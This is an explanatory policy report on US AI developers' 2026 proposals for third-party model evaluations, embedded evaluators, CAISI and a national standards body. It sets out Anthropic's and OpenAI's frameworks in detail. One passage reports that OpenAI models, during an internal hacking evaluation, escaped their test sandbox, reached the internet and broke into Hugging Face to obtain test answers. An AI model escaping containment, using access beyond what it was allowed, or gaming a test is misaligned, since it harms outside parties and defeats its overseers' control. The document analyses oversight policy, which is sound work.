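# AI companies' calls for independent evaluations and a national AI safety council

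## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems in the United States asked the federal government to regulate them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test their strongest models before public release, and a single national body to set the standards for those tests. They disagree about what that body should be, who should pay for it and whether anyone should have the power to stop a model. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises, and as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the matter.

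The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computing used in training or by measured capability. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer, and laws often add a revenue threshold to exclude small firms.

### Evaluations, audits and embedded evaluators

A model evaluation is a test of an AI system. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, to find out what it can do, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models on mock computer networks and, according to OpenAI (2026), found them increasingly able to keep up long attacks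 with many steps. A developer that gets a result like this might make the model refuse hacking requests from the general public, then test it again before deciding about release. A third-party evaluation is one done by people outside the company.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer does what the law or its own safety framework requires. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for measuring severe risks and deciding what safeguards they call for. The audit assesses the company's conduct, so passing it doesn't show that a model is safe, and a company with a harmless model could still fail. The closest thing to a working example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed on 29 September 2026. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes it, each company should run internal controls that monitor its models during training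 and deployment, set up a team to oversee those controls, and have an outside party assess both the controls and the team's oversight. The team and the outside party each report to an independent committee of the board. An auditor in that role might go through the logs to check whether the monitoring ran and whether anybody acted on the alerts.

The Accord is voluntary. California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

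An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, plans to give embedded evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The term describes the evaluator's access more than the work, which can include testing a model, checking a procedure or noticing a problem that no one had asked about.

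People use these words loosely, including in official texts. The Accord refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire someone who does only one of the two jobs.

### CAISI

The federal government already has a centre for testing AI. President Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Lutnick complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre kept much of its technical work. Its tasks include helping industry write voluntary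 standards, testing models for capabilities that affect national security (mostly hacking, biological and chemical weapons), and looking for backdoors in foreign systems.

CAISI tests models by agreement with their makers. Anthropic and OpenAI had such agreements first, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share unreleased models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reported. CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that its evaluations, however rigorous, are not independent of the industry. Some people in the industry worry instead that CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly.

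CAISI's place in government has also become less clear. News reports since October 2026 refer to a Commerce Department unit called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is almost certainly CAISI under a new name, since President Trump ordered agencies in September to stop saying "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

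Under that order, the executive branch uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead, Tom's Hardware reported. The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Anyone who proposes to build on CAISI has to consider that the White House may run it directly.

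### What "national AI safety council" can mean

No developer appears to have proposed a body with exactly this name. The phrase is a loose label for several quite different institutions.

One proposal is to strengthen CAISI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. OpenAI wanted civilian scientists to evaluate risks, but the White House had just given that job to the National Security Agency, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted.

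Anthropic's Amodei wants an AI agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) calls this an "FAA for AI". The agency could block the release of an AI system, just as the FAA can ground an aircraft.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with industry funding and government supervision. By mid-September OpenAI and Anthropic were working with Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic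 May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported.

The comparison with FINRA may not hold, though. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body on their own, without government oversight. A private body without that oversight is closer to a trade association than to FINRA, whatever standards it sets.

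### How the companies came to ask for this

In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Governments and leading AI companies agreed to test new models before and after deployment, with governments responsible for seeing that external testing took place. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, saying that companies should not "mark their own homework". *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that several companies pledged to support third-party evaluations at a second summit, in Seoul in 2024. The companies had therefore accepted outside testing in principle fairly early, but only as a promise they could keep in their own way.

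In March 2025 the companies responded to the new Trump administration's request for comments on its planned AI strategy. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reviews their responses, which fell far short of demanding regulation. Anthropic came closest to proposing a mandate, saying the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. Google wanted the Commerce Department to lead on voluntary evaluations. It also wanted preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. OpenAI, which did not want any mandatory testing, also asked for preemption and offered voluntary cooperation with a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute in return.

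Transformer hoped these submissions would end the theory that AI companies talk about risk to get rules that keep competitors out. The submissions are decent evidence against that theory for 2025, when the companies had an open invitation to ask for such rules and mostly asked for the opposite, but they don't establish what the same companies want now.

By the summer of 2026 the positions had changed considerably. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. Hassabis published the standards-body proposal on 14 July. Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that the heads of all three companies had written similar proposals within five weeks, during which the US government had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models. All three wanted independent testing before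 release and a single body that could restrict models it judged too dangerous.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had made the models less likely than usual to refuse requests, to measure the most they could do. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and arranged for two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

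The companies had already asked for outside testing before the incident. The incident matters because one of the models that caused the harm was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring outsiders to test models before release would not have applied to it. After July it was much harder to defend a scheme that started only when a product was ready for customers. Some of the companies' own staff wanted to go further. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that a week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down.

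On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called that a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI need not wait for them. The same month OpenAI, which had opposed mandatory testing eighteen months earlier, asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

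Not everyone joined the calls. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination and said each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Trump called the warnings a hoax, then hosted the companies on 29 September for the signing of the Accord.

On 30 November the companies tried again, and this time the subject was speed as much as testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists what they would involve:

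- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally (that is, uses it within the company)
- independent testing, with a government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it takes its models further

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with less and less human work.

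OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new threshold. It names no body to enforce this. Its reason for wanting shared rules is that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals were holding to comparable standards. Anthropic, which has delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks, has the same difficulty. Hassabis, for Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

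David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, objected that slowing down was not enough.

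### The positions and the disputes

Those who want frontier development to continue hold four main positions. Anthropic wants outside testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block models. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a stronger federal centre would test models and advise on them but could not block them. Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body. The White House, Meta and other opponents of a mandate would leave testing voluntary and each developer responsible for its own models.

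They part ways on four questions:

- Who should choose the evaluators, and who should pay them?
- Are the tests reliable enough to decide whether a model may be released?
- Who, if anyone, should have the power to stop a model?
- Would mandatory testing shut out smaller developers?

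## Anthropic: mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models

Anthropic wants more binding rules than the other large developers do. It has set them out in a policy framework in June 2026, a draft bill that leaked in October, and a list of legislative principles on 30 November. The versions differ most on the government's power to block a model. The June version is cautious about this power, the October version makes it very narrow, and the November version makes it broad. Praise or criticism of "Anthropic's plan" may therefore be accurate for only some versions.

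### Why Anthropic no longer thinks transparency is enough

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. It backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell how, or how to test for the danger, so a detailed law might easily have regulated the wrong things. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei warns that when a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can then rewrite its policy, but Congress can't easily rewrite a law. Anthropic saw transparency as a way to gather evidence for a better-targeted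 law later.

Amodei now thinks there is enough evidence to justify going beyond transparency laws. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, in Amodei's account, showed that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, infrastructure and national security. Amodei expects biological risks to follow, and then perhaps risks from AI acting on its own. A transparency law doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after publishing an alarming test result, and this gap has become important as models have grown more capable. Because Congress can take years to pass a law, waiting for better evidence could mean legislating after the harm has occurred.

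Amodei bases his approach to regulation on the rules for cars, drugs and above all aircraft, which the economy depends on and which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. An aircraft maker can't simply publish its test results and start selling, and Amodei doesn't think the developer of a frontier model should be able to either. He argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should have gone further and made testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The most powerful systems may one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft and need stricter rules, but in June Amodei didn't want to write those rules yet.

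The aviation analogy is a good argument for compulsory outside testing but a poor guide to how it would work. Aviation regulators know a great deal about how planes fail, whereas Anthropic (2026), in the Advanced AI Framework published with the essay, calls the discipline of evaluating AI "young" and accepts that a mature set of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. A new aircraft design also needs the FAA's certificate before it goes into service, but Anthropic's framework includes no such permit.

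### What the June framework would require

The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a model with three times the threshold amount of computing, but earned $100 million and spent $400 million on research, would be exempt however dangerous the model was. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

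Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up any of the other three

Each developer would also have to publish a safety framework, name the executive accountable for it and certify every year that the company has complied. It would issue a system card, which describes a model's tests, capabilities and limitations, whenever it released a model that was materially more capable in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards. Every six months it would publish a risk report on its models as a whole, with an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic says someone who reads the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk as someone with all of the developer's information. Developers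 could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they noted what kind of material they removed. They would have to report critical incidents to the agency within 15 days, protect their models against theft and regularly test their own defences.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer must start to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator gets the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models and "reasonable responses" to relevant questions. It then publishes a review covering how rigorous the risk report is, whether the redactions are justified and whether the evaluator disagrees with the developer's risk estimate. Evaluators can generally publish what they like apart from confidential material, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. Anthropic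 leaves open whether evaluators should need a licence, and would like the government to be able to do these reviews itself eventually.

A developer that skips a required evaluation, publishes no safety framework or fails to report an incident would face civil penalties. These would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue, but Anthropic doesn't propose specific amounts. Anthropic's framework would also prohibit intentionally false or misleading statements about compliance, and retaliation against whistleblowers.

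On blocking a model, Anthropic offers options instead of a single design. An agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews and look for any of these violations:

- The developer hasn't completed or published something the law requires.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

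The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers worried about abuse could require the agency to go to court for any of these measures and bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

If the developer and the evaluator both conclude that a model is safe enough, a government scientist who disagrees has no grounds to block it, so the choice of evaluator decides most cases. The June framework also does not require a developer to wait for the evaluator before releasing a model. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old. In practice, the framework is closer to inspection after release, backed by the threat of blocking the developer's next model, than to aircraft certification.

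Anthropic also wanted to keep state laws in place unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework, and even then it wanted preemption to be "surgical". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* interprets this position as a direct challenge to the White House's push to block state laws.

### Models that never leave the company, and documents evaluators can't demand

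In OpenAI's July incident, models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a useful test of the June text because Anthropic wrote the text without knowing about the break-in. Under that text, the research prototype involved would not have needed a system card, since OpenAI never meant to release it. It would have appeared in a risk report only if it was substantially riskier than OpenAI's public models, and then perhaps months later.

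The duty to report incidents might not have covered the break-in either. Under the June text, developers must report theft of or malicious tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that none of these applied, because the break-in injured nobody and its target was another company.

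It is also unclear whether the June blocking power covers internal use. The remedies concern "deployment", which a court might read to include internal use because the framework elsewhere mentions models that a developer "deploys internally". But the remedies don't include stopping a training run. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the lack of a power over internal use "a huge hole in previous rules", but admits that such a power had no chance politically before the Hugging Face break-in.

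Evaluators' access to documents is similarly limited. They can insist on the full versions of the risk report and the system cards, both written by the developer, but they have no right to raw test logs, records of near misses or internal messages. To learn what those records contain, they have to ask questions and rely on the developer's judgment of what counts as a reasonable answer. They do have some leverage, because giving evaluators too little access for a serious evaluation is one of the violations that can lead to a block.

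### The October draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if several conditions held at once:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- The harm at stake is more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
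- The danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
- The Commerce Department asks for the suspension, and a federal judge in the District of Columbia orders it.

No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

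These conditions exclude much that the June framework covered. Under that framework, a developer that denied its evaluator proper access could lose the right to release its next model. The draft allows a block only for imminent danger, whereas a "significant" risk was enough in June. It also drops automated research from the dangers that can justify a block, a month after Amodei named it as a main reason to slow down.

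The word "imminent" narrows the power most. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That far exceeds the $1 billion threshold. But a danger 6 to 12 months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, so Anthropic's bill might not have let the government act on the warning Anthropic's chief executive had just given.

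Anthropic took the figures from California's SB 53. In that law, as CounselStack reproduces it, they define a "catastrophic risk", which developers must plan for and disclose. In the draft bill, they are part of the test for whether a court may stop a model. The threshold is tolerable for planning and disclosure rules but high for a power to stop a model in an emergency. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still apply because the condition concerns harm that might happen, but the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge of that risk without a precedent.

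Critics objected mainly to the court process. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin at length in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin objected that Commerce would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would owe its findings no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The draft also apparently stops states from suspending dangerous models. Calvin concluded that the public would be less protected than under existing law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, noted that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and so, by the standard Anthropic set in June, shouldn't override state law at all.

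Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on the secretary's own written finding (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). That bill also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but defines it loosely as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The larger difference is therefore that Anthropic's draft requires a judge to agree before the government can act, and the FRONTIER Act does not.

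One credible reason to prefer the judge is that emergency powers, according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has cause to worry about such abuse, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

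Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language and didn't contain everything the company wanted. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wants a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but with safeguards because the power to halt a model is substantial. Cimino accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". The company would revise the section on state law and was open to reconsidering the harm thresholds. Cimino also pointed to two changes since the summer. The draft now lets a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and it requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

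These changes address the Hugging Face incident better than the June text did. Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but rejected the comparison with workplace safety, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. The burden of proof is a bigger problem than the need for a judge, since a court order needn't be slow. That burden is especially hard to meet if the government's only information from inside the company comes from an evaluator the company picked. If critics describe the draft accurately, it probably sets the bar too high by Cimino's own test.

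### From testing models to pacing their development

Amodei had moved past the June framework before the draft bill leaked. In the September essay, Amodei argued that outside testing wasn't enough if capabilities kept improving faster than anyone could make them safe. Amodei attributed this change of mind to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and to the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei urged every frontier developer to treat the break-in as if it had happened to them.

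The essay also explains why Amodei did not support slowing down in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, both about how to build AI well and about how it goes wrong. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

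The September plan has three steps. Each company hosts embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited antitrust exemptions for safety work, because companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A company whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

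Part 2, on 30 November, turned this into the five principles for legislation, which run from risk assessments to safety thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would cover only frontier companies. Risk assessments before training, internal use and release would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block training runs, internal use or releases. Embedded evaluators would work like bank supervisors. Amodei prefers the safety thresholds to a cap on computing power because they would hold back only models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

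Amodei wants these measures to be compulsory because a single company that breaks its promises could endanger the public. He still opposes a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he pairs the plan with tighter controls on chip exports to China.

On paper, the November principles close the gap over internal models. OpenAI's prototype would have needed an assessment before training and another before internal use, and regulators could have stopped it at either point. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), regulators could also act under clear procedures against a risk that society can't accept, whereas the October bill required an imminent catastrophe. But the law would have to define an unacceptable risk, and the October dispute was largely about such definitions and procedures. Amodei calls the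 principles "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" and proposes no values for the capability thresholds. A qualified agency would set them, perhaps CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

The evaluators' position also improves, though less certainly. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the September essay's proposal would give them access to a company's systems and internal risk assessments, which is far more than two documents and a right to ask questions. "Employee-like" access still needs a definition, because employees can't open every file in a company. Anthropic has begun such an arrangement with METR, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers are already giving evaluators less than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming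 its risk reports. By his account, Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real policy.

The November essay departs from the October bill on state law. Amodei now wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. If Anthropic stands by this, it will have to withdraw or rewrite much of its draft.

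### The waiting period, and what Anthropic has done so far

Amodei accepts AI that helps researchers build new models, but wants a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people. Models can't do that yet but could "in the near future", Amodei said, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For 60 to 90 days, a substantially more capable model could contribute to its successors only through safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the new model before it helps build the next one.

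How much this would slow progress depends on how often developers finish new models. If a developer finished a much more capable model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for about half the time until the next one, and a 60-day wait for about a third. The developer could keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop.

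If the waiting period starts when training ends, a developer might also use unfinished versions of the model for research and declare training complete later. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor for each saved version they want to use. They could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to save fewer versions for testing. An auditor could lift the restriction early in an emergency, for instance if the version were needed to counter a model already doing damage. This proposal is stricter than Amodei's in one respect, because it delays nearly all internal use of a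 new model, not only its use in building the next one.

Anthropic is trying out a weaker rule on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. That is about 8% of the six-month cycle above. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, each day of waiting has a commercial cost, which helps explain why Anthropic has chosen 14 days for itself but would accept 60 to 90 under a law that also binds its rivals.

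Its other measures are more substantial. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and will delay it further if safety and security haven't improved enough by then. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News reports that the company now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computing clusters, and that small-scale research and development continues during the delay. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end any of them when it likes, and Amodei wants a law to fix this weakness in voluntary promises.

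## OpenAI: a federal testing centre that advises and does not block

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that outside testing of the most capable models should be compulsory, but it would not let the tester stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June, proposes that CAISI examine these models before public release and recommend changes. The developer would then decide what to do. OpenAI has since moved towards limits on development itself, and by November it was proposing thresholds that developers would commit not to cross.

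### Why OpenAI would leave the release decision with developers

OpenAI thinks elected governments should set the rules for frontier AI. Developers currently write most of their own, and OpenAI doesn't think the pace of AI should be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". But legislators can't write good rules without information about the technology, and they know little about how much of AI development is done by AI. OpenAI thinks this automation may be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. The federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. OpenAI therefore thinks the most urgent need is for an institution that finds out what frontier models can do and tells legislators.

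A testing centre needs enough expertise before it is given more power. If it had a veto but too few experts, it could delay harmless models for months or officially approve a dangerous one. OpenAI therefore wants CAISI to take on new duties one at a time, each with the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out. The company also wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", and wants developers to be able to keep releasing models in stages and learning from each stage.

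In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that testing is unlikely to turn into a licensing system if a civilian centre does most of it without classification. Ball thought President Trump's June executive order, which made the process classified, carried more of that risk.

This position is coherent, but if elected government is to set the pace while developers decide each release, Congress has to turn CAISI's findings into law fairly quickly. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take years.

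### The seven minimum requirements

OpenAI would base the federal law on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It calls this "reverse federalism", because states work out common rules first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. At a minimum, the law would include:

- evaluations for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control and misalignment, and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, along with safeguards and an explanation of why any remaining risk is under control
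- published safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets
- a yearly audit by an independent third party
- reports of critical safety incidents
- protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
- protection for whistleblowers
- enforceable penalties for breaking the rules, and no blanket immunity from liability

Most of these provisions have a counterpart in Anthropic's June framework. Their effect would depend on definitions that OpenAI doesn't give. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, in a paper also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan points out that the evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules all rely on the undefined term "severe risk". The term "critical safety incident" could be as troublesome. Congress passed a law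 on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Khan also objects that a developer would write its own safety framework and report, and choose what to redact. The yearly auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, but not whether the report is complete. Khan proposes filing an unredacted copy with a regulator. Anthropic's framework is stronger on this point because its evaluators would see the unredacted report.

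The incident rule had another gap, which became obvious seven weeks later. It covered incidents "involving deployed models", which might have left out the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since proposed a rule that fits the case much better. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model circumvents without permission during development or evaluation, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

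### Building up CAISI before making its tests compulsory

Congress would first make CAISI permanent and fund it. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive pay, borrow experts and data from the national security agencies, and use classified computers. But Khan notes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form. A credible centre would also have to recruit from the companies it tests, and OpenAI proposes no rules on conflicts of interest.

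Once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", Congress would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. OpenAI sets no date for this and doesn't say who would decide that CAISI was ready. An administration that disliked the requirement could postpone it indefinitely by keeping the centre small.

The evaluation would cover what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. Thresholds in the rules would determine when an updated version needs a new evaluation, so developers wouldn't have to resubmit a model after every small change. CAISI could recommend mitigations. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, but could release the model whatever CAISI finds.

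The statute would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Without this rule, CAISI could block a model by being slow, and an administration could use delay to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the companies, finds it hard to argue against a compulsory evaluation that has a time limit and can't by itself block a release.

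Khan objects that if several developers finished models in the same month, some might be released untested because CAISI's evaluators had too much to do. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems better because it would give CAISI more time without giving it a veto. The law would also have to pause the deadline while a developer was slow to provide access, a problem that OpenAI doesn't address.

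### How the audit, the evaluation and the periodic assessment differ

CAISI's evaluations would cover only models being prepared for public release. OpenAI accepts that this wouldn't show the government enough about how capabilities develop, so it also proposes periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds. The yearly audit would be a third outside check.

| | Yearly audit | CAISI evaluation | Periodic assessment |
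|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the company follows the safety rules and its own framework | A model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | Progress towards recursive self-improvement, internal use of models, security and monitoring |
| Who does it | An independent third party that the developer retains | CAISI | An organisation that CAISI has certified |
| When | Every year | Before public release | At intervals not yet set |
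| Who gets the results | Not specified | The public, through the developer | CAISI |

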